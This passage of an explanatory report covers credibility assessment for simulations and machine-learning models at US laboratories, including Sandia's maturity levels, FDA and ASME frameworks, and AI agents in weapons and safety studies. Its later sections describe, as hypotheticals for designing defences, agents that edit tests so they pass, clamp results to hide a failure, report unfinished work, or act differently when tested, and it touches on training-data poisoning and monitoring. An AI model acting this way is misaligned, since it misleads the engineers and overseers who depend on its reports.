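| Code verification | Little testing | Regular unit and regression tests | Observed order for some algorithms | Observed order for all important algorithms |
| Solution verification | Error unknown or large | Rough estimate of the error | Small error for some outputs; other people check the inputs | Small error for all important outputs; other people repeat the main runs |
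| Validation | Few comparisons with experiments | Comparisons of limited relevance, or with poor measurements | Some key outputs, with good measurements in the simpler tests | All important outputs, under relevant conditions, with mostly blind predictions of system tests |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Single runs only | Variation and lack of knowledge mixed together | The two kept apart | The two kept apart, with errors in the form of the model included |

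Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. A team that meets only some of the requirements for level 2 can give itself a fractional score, such as 1.5.

Level 0 is enough for an early study of options, and level 1 is enough to help with a design. Level 2 suits a high-consequence system when the simulation supports other evidence. Level 3 is for decisions that rest mainly on simulation because full testing is impossible.

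Independent review becomes more important at higher levels. At level 2, the team needs some review, which can be informal or internal. At level 3, it needs formal review by the customer or by people outside the organization. The same document's summary is stricter, requiring internal reviewers at level 1 and external ones at level 2, so two careful assessors could reasonably give different scores.

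Oberkampf and colleagues also limit the scores for validation and uncertainty to two levels above the lower of the two verification scores. They had often found that people comparing a simulation with an experiment wrongly assumed that the code was correct and the numerical error small. The limit seems too generous, because a team that has never estimated its grid error can still score 2 for validation, even though a grid error of 5 degrees can make a simulation with the wrong conductivity match the experiment.

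### Grading the insulating cover

Suppose the laboratory wants to approve the cover using a detailed simulation and one full-scale fire test. An error would have serious consequences, but the decision doesn't depend on the simulation alone, so the manager sets a target of 2 for every element. The team then grades its work:

| Element | Evidence so far | Achieved | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Includes the screws but not the gap around the edge | 1.5 | 2 |
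| Physics and materials | Charring model tuned to a similar material | 1 | 2 |
| Code verification | Order tests for heat conduction, with internal review | 2 | 2 |
| Solution verification | One grid, no error estimate | 0 | 2 |
| Validation | Good furnace tests; one fire test with poorly measured heat flow; internal review | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Random sampling that mixes variation between fires with doubt about the conductivity | 1 | 2 |

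Oberkampf and colleagues color such a table green where the work meets the target, yellow where it falls short by up to one level, pink for up to two and red for up to three. In this table, solution verification is pink, code verification and validation are green, and the rest are yellow.

The manager should deal with solution verification first. Two runs on coarser grids would take little computing and could change the validation score too. If the grid error turns out to be 5 degrees, the agreement with the furnace tests may be a coincidence, and the team will have to repeat the comparison.

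The charring tests will take longest, because the laboratory has to make samples and book a furnace, so the manager should order them immediately. Oberkampf and colleagues report that poor coordination between simulation and experiment was one of the most common and damaging problems in the weapons program's validation work.

The other two shortfalls need only more computing. The team can repeat its random sampling for several fixed conductivities and run the simulation once with the edge gap included. If the edge gap changes the temperature by only a tenth of a degree, the manager could reasonably lower the target for geometry instead of paying for a more detailed model.

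The manager could also rely less on the simulation by adding a second fire test or making the cover thicker. Aiming for level 3 everywhere would probably waste money, since each level costs considerably more than the one before.

### What the scores measure

The scores describe how thoroughly a team did the work, not how accurate its prediction is. A team could earn a 3 for validation by showing, with excellent experiments, that its model predicts temperatures 40 degrees too high. Oberkampf and colleagues had seen users confuse high scores with accuracy often enough to warn about it repeatedly.

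For example, a team that had never studied uncertainty might find that variation in weld strength has a large effect on its results. Its score for uncertainty would rise from 0 to 1. The prediction would be as accurate as before, but the decision maker would now know about the effect of the welds. Scores for solution verification do partly reflect accuracy, because the higher levels require the numerical error to be small.

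A decision maker therefore needs the predicted temperature, its uncertainty and the margin as well as the scores. The scores help the decision maker judge whether to believe the uncertainty.

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly advise against combining the six scores into one. They compare averaging the scores to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. The levels within an element have an order, but nobody knows how many levels of geometry equal one level of code verification. Raising the cover's geometry score to 3 would increase its average from 1.25 to 1.5, although the team would still know nothing about the grid error.

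They also recognize that managers will ask for a single figure anyway, and suggest always giving the minimum, average and maximum together instead. For the cover these are 0, 1.25 and 2, and seeing the zero should at least lead someone to ask about it.

### Experience at Sandia

By 2012 Sandia had gone through three versions of the model and was still unhappy with how people used it. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that for some assessments a single analyst quickly filled in the table, while for others a team met several times to agree on scores. The main benefit was that team members talked to one another more. Only a few assessments had improved communication with the customer or changed a program's plans. Some participants were glad to have learned a lot, but another reaction was "this was a waste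 of my time, my customer trusts me".

Hills and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and trained specialists to join each assessment, alongside an analyst, a code developer, an experimenter and the customer. They tried the new version on four projects, including a study of the B61 bomb carried under an aircraft. The teams found the process worthwhile but complained that it was "too complicated, too subjective". Customers tended to let the simulation experts, who were the people being assessed, set the target levels. Some teams had no phenomena ranking table, and some people did not know what one was.

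After the trials, Hills and colleagues made the ranking table a precondition. They also added elements for the customer's requirements and the quality of the experimental data, bringing the total to nine. When a team cannot agree on a score, it now reports the lowest, middle and highest opinions. This is a sensible answer to the complaint about subjectivity because it shows the disagreement. A stronger answer would be to have two teams grade the same simulation separately and compare their scores.

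Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a team can run three grids that are all too coarse and still record a grid study. Requiring teams to submit their evidence and having an outsider read it helps more than refining the wording of the levels. Hills and colleagues also disagree that nuclear weapons work must always reach level 2. They see the model's purpose as providing information, and results with lower scores often help a decision maker.

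It seems better to admit that the levels from 0 to 3 are grades and to be clear about what they measure. Hills and colleagues insist that the goal was never to "grade" simulations, and they shortened "maturity level" to "level" for that reason. But people will treat a number beside a target as a grade whatever the column is called, and Sandia's own slides were using "maturity levels" again by 2018.

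They also considered including the analyst's skill as an element but left it out as "too hot to handle". In some comparisons, different people got very different answers from the same code, which suggests that the analyst's skill matters a great deal.

### A version for machine learning

Some of these elements do not fit a trained network. One that predicts the cover's temperature from its thickness, its conductivity and the heat of the fire has no screws to leave out and no grid to refine. Oldfield (2023) and Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, describe how Sandia has adapted the model:

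| For a simulation | For a trained model | What the team would check for the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Data representation | Whether the training examples include covers and fires like those in the intended use |
| Physics and materials | Domain awareness | Whether the predictions conserve energy |
| Code and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Whether the software is correct and the training has worked |
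| No equivalent | Explainability | Why the network gives the answers it does |
| Validation | Validation | Whether predictions match measurements that played no part in training |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Which uncertainties more data would reduce |

Putting data first makes sense because a network learns about covers only from its examples. "Domain awareness" is broader than physics because laboratories also use machine learning where the important rules are not physical laws.

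Merging the two kinds of verification is more questionable. The rationale is that a trained model does not start from equations, but its training can still leave numerical errors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* reduces the merged element to "code correctness", with a question about software quality. A team could answer that question well without measuring a learning curve or retraining the network from different starting weights. Acquesta acknowledges that this element is one of the hardest to define. Keeping a separate element for numerical error would probably be safer.

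Hybrid models need both the older checks for equation-based models and the newer ones for neural networks. Acquesta's example is a standard epidemic model with a neural network added to account for what the equations leave out. The network can make the model more realistic, but it adds uncertainty about its weights and design to the uncertainty in the original equations.

Acquesta also distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Trust is a state of the decision maker, trustworthiness is a property of the model, and credibility is the technical basis for trustworthiness. The distinction is useful because a person can trust a model that has no evidence to support it.

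### Whether an explanation is evidence of correctness

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave a particular answer. In one common method, analysts change the inputs slightly, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. For the cover, the formula might show that the strength of the fire affects the output most and the conductivity much less, which would agree with the earlier sensitivity analysis of the simulation.

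That is some evidence in the network's favor. If the explanation had shown that the prediction depended mostly on which furnace the sample came from, the team would have found a serious fault that an ordinary test score could miss.

But a network trained on simulations with the coarse three-point grid would respond to its inputs in much the same sensible way, and its answers would still be about 5 degrees too low. The explanation can show that a network relies on reasonable inputs and that its output changes with them in a reasonable direction, but establishing accuracy requires comparing the output with measurements.

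The explanation may also be wrong about the network. In *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024) stress that an explanation only approximates the model, so someone has to assess it too. The team could check the simple formula by comparing its outputs with the network's on new inputs. A close match would show that the formula describes the network well, though the network could still be wrong about covers.

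Brian Gallagher of Livermore points out in insideHPC's *Livermore Lab Team Boosts Trust in AI for Science* (2023) that researchers developed many of these methods on photographs, which people can divide into parts such as wheels or whiskers. Much scientific data has no such parts, so highlighting a region of it may mean nothing to an expert.

Goode and colleagues propose maturity levels for machine learning explanations, similar to those used for simulations. Level 0 requires no explanations. At level 1 the team applies some explanations, and at level 2 it must also assess them, both for single predictions and for the model as a whole. Level 3 requires comprehensive explanation and assessment, with reviewers from outside the institution. Goode and colleagues noted that the field had no agreed standards and put little emphasis on testing explanations. In a 2025 poster, *Evaluating the Maturity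 Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, they described that emphasis as slowly growing.

Goode and colleagues would allow a model that nobody can interpret, but from level 1 upward the team must justify, with increasing rigor, why it is better than a simpler one. This requirement may be the most practical part of the proposal. If a short formula predicts the cover's temperature to within a degree, the laboratory doesn't need a network or an explanation of one.

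### Matching the rigor to the consequences

The amount of evidence a model needs depends mainly on how bad an error would be and how much the decision relies on the model. Suppose engineers use the cover simulation to choose which of three thicknesses to test in a real fire. A mistake would waste a test. Using the simulation to replace the fire test requires far more evidence, even though the code and results are the same, because a mistake could put a faulty cover on a weapon.

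Sandia and NASA both set their target levels on this basis. NASA began work on a standard for models and simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Oberkampf and colleagues reviewed an interim version from 2006, which had two scales for the credibility of results. The first full version, in 2008, graded eight factors from 0 to 4. One factor was the qualifications of the people involved, a subject Sandia's team later avoided.

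The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote its V&V 40 standard for simulations of medical devices. Users first state the question they want to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. They then assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Higher risk requires more rigorous verification and validation.

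The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has carried these ideas over to AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering the question.
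3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, including how to describe the training data and evaluate the model.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

For example, a company might use a network to predict how much of a drug reaches a patient's blood. The network has little influence if doctors will measure the blood levels anyway, but high influence if its prediction replaces the measurement. In that case, a wrong prediction could lead to a dose large enough to harm someone. A company that can't gather enough evidence to replace the measurement could go back to using the network alongside it.

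In its draft, FDA used only the general concepts of V&V 40, which ASME wrote for physics-based models, and left out detailed tests such as grid studies. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, or office tasks that don't affect patients or the reliability of a study.

A model's influence on a decision is easy to underestimate. A company might rate it as low because a doctor reviews every output, but if the doctor almost always agrees, the output determines the decision in practice. An assessor should ask how often the doctor has overruled the model.

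The draft is not binding, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* still listed it as awaiting finalization in 2026. In January of that year, the agency and its European counterpart published ten broader principles, *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer then left. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted Tala Fakhouri, one of the contacts listed on the draft, as saying it was now unclear who was leading AI work across the agency. In November, FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework a key priority. Under an executive order from September, the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the final version may have a different title.

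### Nuclear regulators and ASME's unfinished framework

Nuclear regulators have long judged computed evidence. According to Oberkampf and colleagues, their rules require risk studies of reactors and waste stores to be reproducible, traceable and well documented. Sandia's model gives no points for any of this, on the grounds that documentation proves only that evidence exists, not that it is good. But regulators can't check evidence they can't trace, so the requirement seems right for any result that outsiders have to judge.

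Joshua Kaizer, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who has reviewed more than 30 safety analyses since 2006, chairs the ASME subcommittee on machine learning. The subcommittee has been trying to write a framework for judging the credibility of trained models. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* describes the questions it has struggled with. One is why machine learning should need special treatment when engineers have fitted formulas to data for over a century. Another is whether one framework can cover every use and still be specific enough to help with any of them.

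Kaizer's proposal covers only models that predict physical quantities. It starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and works out the evidence a team needs to support each one. Kaizer's reason for using axioms is that existing frameworks grew out of experience with past mistakes, so they may miss new kinds of error. The approach is promising, but reviewers would still have to judge whether a team has enough evidence for each axiom, so some of the subjectivity that bothered Sandia's teams would remain.

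The proposal also treats a physics-based model as a special case of a model fitted to data, one where people know more than they could learn from the data alone. Sandia has separate tables for simulations and trained models. A single framework would suit hybrids better. The Humboldt Glacier model, for example, has a network inside a conventional solver. A team following Sandia's approach would have to fill in both tables for it and then decide for itself how an error in the network affects the rest of the simulation.

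## Applying these methods to language models and AI agents

A surrogate for the insulating cover only predicts a temperature, but a general-purpose language model can summarize old fire tests, write the cover program, choose the grid and draft the recommendation. An agent built on the same model can do all of this without stopping for instructions. The laboratories already use such language models, including for classified work.

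### From Venado to the Genesis Mission

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories share it. The uses include analyzing diagnostic data, designing experiments, and studying how plutonium ages. Staff across the national laboratories were already using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, according to the announcement, which gives no error rates for any of them.

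Some experts were more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) collected the views of 15 laboratory experts on using AI to protect nuclear material and facilities. Several thought language models could be useful for summarizing documents, but one saw "no clear use case" for the models yet, and others wanted them carefully evaluated before deployment.

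On November 24, 2025, President Trump made the use of AI in the laboratories national policy with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, data and experiments in one platform, and to create agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

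The Genesis Mission has grown quickly. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that eleven companies have also promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits.

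The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes agents that help design conventional and nuclear weapon components. They would turn requirements into simulation set-ups, generate meshes, and sort the results by importance for experts. The department wants to cut development from years to months while keeping weapon professionals responsible for the high-consequence judgments. That division of labor is sensible, but sorting results also requires judgment, and experts can't correct a result they don't see because the agent ranked it low.

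### What the Mission promises on evaluation

The executive order requires a yearly report to the president on six subjects, including the platform's status, scientific advances, and the platform's partnerships with companies. The accuracy of the models is not one of the six.

In a later fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the Department of Energy promises open tools and benchmarks that test each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. For AI agents that configure and run large simulation campaigns in nuclear safety work, the department says it will need logs of what the agents did and ways to test their outputs, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

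A consortium led from Argonne National Laboratory is building much of this. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that it received $30 million in December 2025. *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of Department of Energy slides from April, reported that the consortium had written more than 330 "cards" describing the abilities, limits and intended uses of models and agents, and had collected 144 responses to a survey of how the laboratories use AI. The consortium was also developing a system that runs models on benchmark tasks, looks for strange responses and broken constraints, and passes some cases to human experts. Other agents would estimate a model's uncertainty and search it for security holes.

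Writing down an intended use is the right first step, because validation depends on it. But a card is only a description, and most of what the department has published on evaluation consists of tools and plans. The slides also list "LLM as a judge", in which one language model checks outputs, possibly those of another, among the useful patterns the consortium found in early demonstrations. This saves experts' time, but it is validation only if the judge has independent measurements to compare the outputs with.

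Darío Gil, who leads the Mission, has set a higher standard. He and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote that scientists must use AI to produce "verifiable results", with the data, methods, code and outputs open to the public, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Classified work on Venado can't fully meet that standard, so reviewers inside the laboratories would have to check what the public can't see.

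### Why the National Academies want new methods

The committee behind the National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) concluded that methods like those for traditional simulations "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models." It gives several reasons:

- A standard foundation model has no physical laws built in, so nothing stops it from predicting temperatures that violate the conservation of energy.
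- Its training involves chance, and its outputs can vary between runs and machines, which makes faults hard to trace.
- Users expect it to work on new physics and new shapes with little adaptation. The committee calls this ability "largely aspirational".
- Companies often keep the model's weights and training data secret, so a laboratory may be unable to find out whether the model saw the test questions in training.

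The committee's conclusion seems a little too strong. Several of its remedies are familiar from simulation, such as checking conservation laws, comparing predictions with experiments, and setting acceptance criteria in advance. Some of its reasons apply mainly to models that predict physical fields on a mesh, and much less to a language model that writes code.

Under the committee's plan for putting a model into service, developers test it first with a simulator, then on the real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it runs beside the live system without controlling anything. They have to qualify it again after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions. A model that fails under some conditions can stay in use under others, or be limited to giving advice.

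The National Academies wrote this plan for tasks such as controlling a fusion machine. A laboratory could adapt it to office work by having an agent repeat 50 studies that analysts are doing anyway, keeping the agent's answers from the analysts, and comparing the results.

### An agent-run study, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks an agent whether the 2-centimeter cover will protect the component in a ten-minute fire. The agent can go wrong at every step:

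| Step | Possible error | Existing check | Check that is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | It computes the wrong quantity | An engineer reviews the quantity of interest | A test of how the agent interprets ambiguous requests |
| Set-up | It uses the conductivity of a different material | A second person traces the inputs to their sources | A list of every assumption the agent made on its own |
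| Run | It gets past a crash by changing the physics | An energy balance, and a comparison with the verified code | A review of each small repair |
| Analysis | It tries many settings and keeps those that match the experiment | A grid study, and measurements held back from the agent | A count of all runs, including discarded ones |
| Report | It describes a grid study that it never finished | Someone else repeats the main runs | A link from each number to the run that produced it |

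The first step, choosing the quantity of interest, is the most dangerous. For the cover, this has been the temperature of the inner face when the fire ends after ten minutes, which the heat equation gives as 105 °C. That is the wrong quantity for the engineer's question, because the outer part of the cover is much hotter by then and its heat keeps moving inward. About a minute after the fire goes out, the inner face reaches 120 °C and the component fails. Cooling the outer face immediately would hardly delay this, because the effect takes more than a minute to reach the inner face.

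The code verification, the grid study and a furnace test that stopped at ten minutes could all be perfect without revealing that the temperature at ten minutes is the wrong quantity to compute. An engineer who has watched heat soak through insulation would ask for the peak temperature, which comes later, and a good agent might too. If the agent computes the ten-minute temperature instead, the later steps will only make the wrong answer look better supported.

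Errors during the run are easier to catch. Suppose the agent chooses 129 grid points and one-second time steps. The cover program is stable on that grid only with steps shorter than about 0.05 seconds, so the temperatures swing wildly and the program stops. The right fix is a shorter step, but an agent that is mainly trying to make the program finish might instead add a line that keeps every temperature between 20 and 400 °C. The run would then end normally, but the energy balance would probably reveal the change, because the cover's average temperature has to rise by exactly 150 °C.

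During analysis, an agent is more likely than a person to find a wrong model that matches an experiment by luck, because it can keep trying variations with little effort. If each wrong model has a 5% chance of matching, and the agent tries 50 unrelated variations, the chance that at least one matches is 92%. The reviewer needs to know that there were 50 attempts, which a report of only the successful one doesn't show. The department's planned logs would help, provided that they include failed runs and the agent cannot edit them.

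### What physics tests show about agents

Physics benchmarks provide some evidence on how often agents get the middle steps right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The agents could search the literature and write and run programs. One problem requires simulating fluid flow over a flat plate, extracting the velocities at a certain height, and measuring the size of the main disturbances.

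OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right (98%) with internet access, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and 92% without it. The choice of model made a large difference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, got 54% with internet access and 50% without.

These results are excellent for single calculations, but a laboratory study usually contains many. If a study needed 20 calculations of this difficulty, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 67% of the time. With one failure in 50, the true failure rate could also be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level.

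The kinds of error a model makes matter as much as its error rate. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on reproducing and extending physics research, models answered with and without tools. Across 209 pairs of answers, tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. This is roughly what one would expect, since a computer can do the algebra but won't correct a wrong premise. It also limits how much code and solution verification can help, because they mainly catch the errors that are already becoming rarer.

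Chandra and colleagues caution that their benchmark starts only once there is an answer to check, after a physicist has built a theory, asked a good question of it and turned the question into a calculation. It therefore can't measure how often an agent would ask for the temperature at ten minutes instead of the peak temperature.

In a 2026 Argonne paper, *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick argue that general tests of language models do not suit science. Popular benchmarks check everyday facts, and developers can tune a model to pass well-known tests without making it more dependable. They also cite a medical experiment in which corrupting 0.001% of the training data led a model to produce harmful content, although it still passed standard medical exams.

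The proposed remedy has three layers: continual attacks by automated testers, a safety agent that monitors messages between other agents, and controls on what enters and leaves the system. It is a concept without test results, and most of it concerns deliberate misuse. The proposal defines reliability as factual accuracy and reproducibility, which is too narrow for engineering. An agent that correctly returns 105 °C for the cover on every run meets this definition even though the component still burns.

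### When the reference answer is wrong

All these scores depend on clear questions and correct reference answers. Chandra and colleagues found after their runs that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, so their grading accepts the different choices they had seen. They warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

The problem is much worse in older benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent model mistakes on six of them. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading, rather than the model, in 148 of 152 cases. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

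Correcting CritPt, a set of research-level questions, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a published 32.3% on 70 questions to 87.5% on the 54 that experts kept. The experts had derived new reference answers and repaired some questions. Most of the gap came from the grading, since the model scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions with their original wording. In April, the Genesis consortium named CritPt as an example of a benchmark for its planned leaderboard, so the consortium should probably use a corrected version.

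The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would have missed wrong answers that matched a wrong reference. Checking a random sample of the apparent successes would show how common such answers are.

Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can show. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and a model that scores 95% must have reproduced some of the errors. This was less of a problem when models were much worse than the people who wrote the questions. Now, when a model disagrees with an old analysis used as the reference, the laboratory has to check both. A third calculation by someone who has seen neither answer is usually the best way to settle the disagreement.

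### Answers that need an experiment

Some tasks don't need a reference answer because checking a solution is much easier than finding it. If an agent returns a solution to a system of a million equations, the laboratory can substitute it back in and see whether the equations hold. Formal proofs are similarly easy to check. Agents are most useful for tasks like these, since a wrong answer wastes little time.

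If the charring model is in doubt, no calculation can settle whether charring loosens the screws in the cover, so someone has to heat a cover in a furnace. That test takes as long when an agent suggests it as when an engineer does.

Computation can still reduce the number of tests. Suppose an agent proposes 100 new insulating materials, of which ten work. A simulation that passes 90% of the good materials and 10% of the bad ones will leave nine of each. The laboratory then has to test 18 materials instead of 100, but half of them will fail the furnace test.

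The National Academies expect foundation models to require "more and different physical experiments", because in high-stakes uses only an experiment can definitively test a prediction. In its list of challenges, however, the department hopes that using AI to monitor and correct the production of nuclear weapons materials will "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". Both could be right if better monitoring replaces repeated tests of familiar materials while new materials get more tests than before. But if agents greatly increase the number of new designs and the number of furnaces stays the same, the laboratories will face pressure to accept simulations in place of tests. They should resist it until the simulations have a good record on similar designs.

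### Which assumptions still hold

The laboratories' methods rest on four assumptions that are easy to overlook because ordinary simulation codes nearly always satisfy them:

| Assumption | Surrogate | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has stated the use | Yes | Only if the laboratory limits it to certain tasks | For the overall task, but the agent chooses the smaller ones |
| The conditions have known limits | Yes, a range for each input | No, any text can be an input | No, and its own actions create new conditions |
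| The version stays fixed | Yes, until someone retrains it | Yes, if the laboratory controls the weights | Only if the model, instructions, tools and stored notes all stay the same |
| It behaves the same when tested | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, and it may be able to change the test |

A surrogate satisfies all four in principle, so most of the older methods still apply to it. The difficulties described earlier, such as the lack of a known convergence rate, make its error harder to measure, but the measurement is still meaningful.

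The hardest part of validating a language model is setting limits on the conditions in which its test results apply. Anyone can see when a cover is thicker than those on which a laboratory tested its surrogate model. But if the laboratory has tested a language model on 500 past questions about covers, it has no comparable rule for deciding whether a question about a new foam is similar enough for the results to apply.

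The laboratory can avoid part of the problem by giving the agent less freedom. For instance, it could let the agent choose only among approved materials, solvers and thickness ranges, and have a fixed program build the input file from those choices. Engineers can then check every choice. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, but it seems worthwhile for a safety study.

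A copy of a model on the laboratory's own machine, such as o3 on Venado, should stay the same until someone replaces it, whereas a company can update a model it offers over the internet. The Genesis consortium, however, is developing software that retrains scientific models when new data start to differ from the old. Retraining keeps the models current but conflicts with the National Academies' rule that developers must qualify a model again after every change. If a laboratory retrains a model monthly and wants to show each time that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases, it needs about 3,600 new tests a year, and the model must pass all of them.

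The last assumption rarely came up before, because a steel plate tears the same way whether or not Sandia is measuring it, and a flow code cannot look up the exact solution. But a language model may have seen the test in training, and an agent can also change the test. An agent told to make the observed order of accuracy come out as 2 could correct the code, or it could edit the test program to print 2.00 whatever the actual result.

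Even rare cheating would matter in a long campaign. If an agent cheated in 2% of runs, it would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once in 20 independent runs.

Cheating would also be worse than an equally frequent ordinary error, because an agent that edits a test disables the check that would have caught the problem. The laboratory should therefore keep the final tests and the held-back measurements where the agent can't read or change them.

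### Whether graded evidence still helps

The strongest reason to keep the existing methods is that most of them test the result, regardless of who produced it. Comparing solutions on three grids reveals a discretization error whether a person or an agent built the grids, and a furnace measurement can check a temperature predicted by either. Agents can also do work that people skip. For example, the team that ran its cover simulation on only one grid could have an agent run it on two more overnight. A table of maturity levels would still show a manager which evidence is missing.

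Skeptics can answer that the levels reward thorough work, and agents can now make work look thorough with very little effort. When an analyst needed three weeks to write a detailed verification report, the report was some evidence of care. An agent can produce a similar report in minutes, even if the grids were too coarse for the results to be meaningful. A busy reviewer with 100 such reports may check only that each section is there.

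Review loses much of its value if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose 10% of an agent's studies contain a serious error, and a reviewer misses one error in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the agent's weaknesses, 1% of all studies still contain a serious error after review. But suppose the reviewer is a second copy of the same model, and half of the errors come from misunderstandings that both copies share. The reviewer then misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5% of all studies still contain a serious error, even though the review records look the same in both cases.

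This objection is serious, but it applies mostly to grading paperwork and letting models review themselves. The older methods remain useful when a laboratory applies them to a particular result and gets at least part of the evidence from outside the model, such as a measurement, an exact solution, or another team's calculation. A general grade for an agent, covering whatever it does next, would be much harder to justify because that grade would rely on all four assumptions in the table.

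A laboratory can also measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Engineers could plant mistakes in agent-written studies, as Knupp did in Salari's flow code. One study could use a wrong conductivity, another could have an unfinished grid study, and a third could report the temperature at ten minutes when the question asked for something else. If the reviewers caught all of 20 planted mistakes, the laboratory could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 14% of mistakes like those. If they caught only the wrong conductivities, the laboratory would know that nobody was checking whether the studies answered the question asked.
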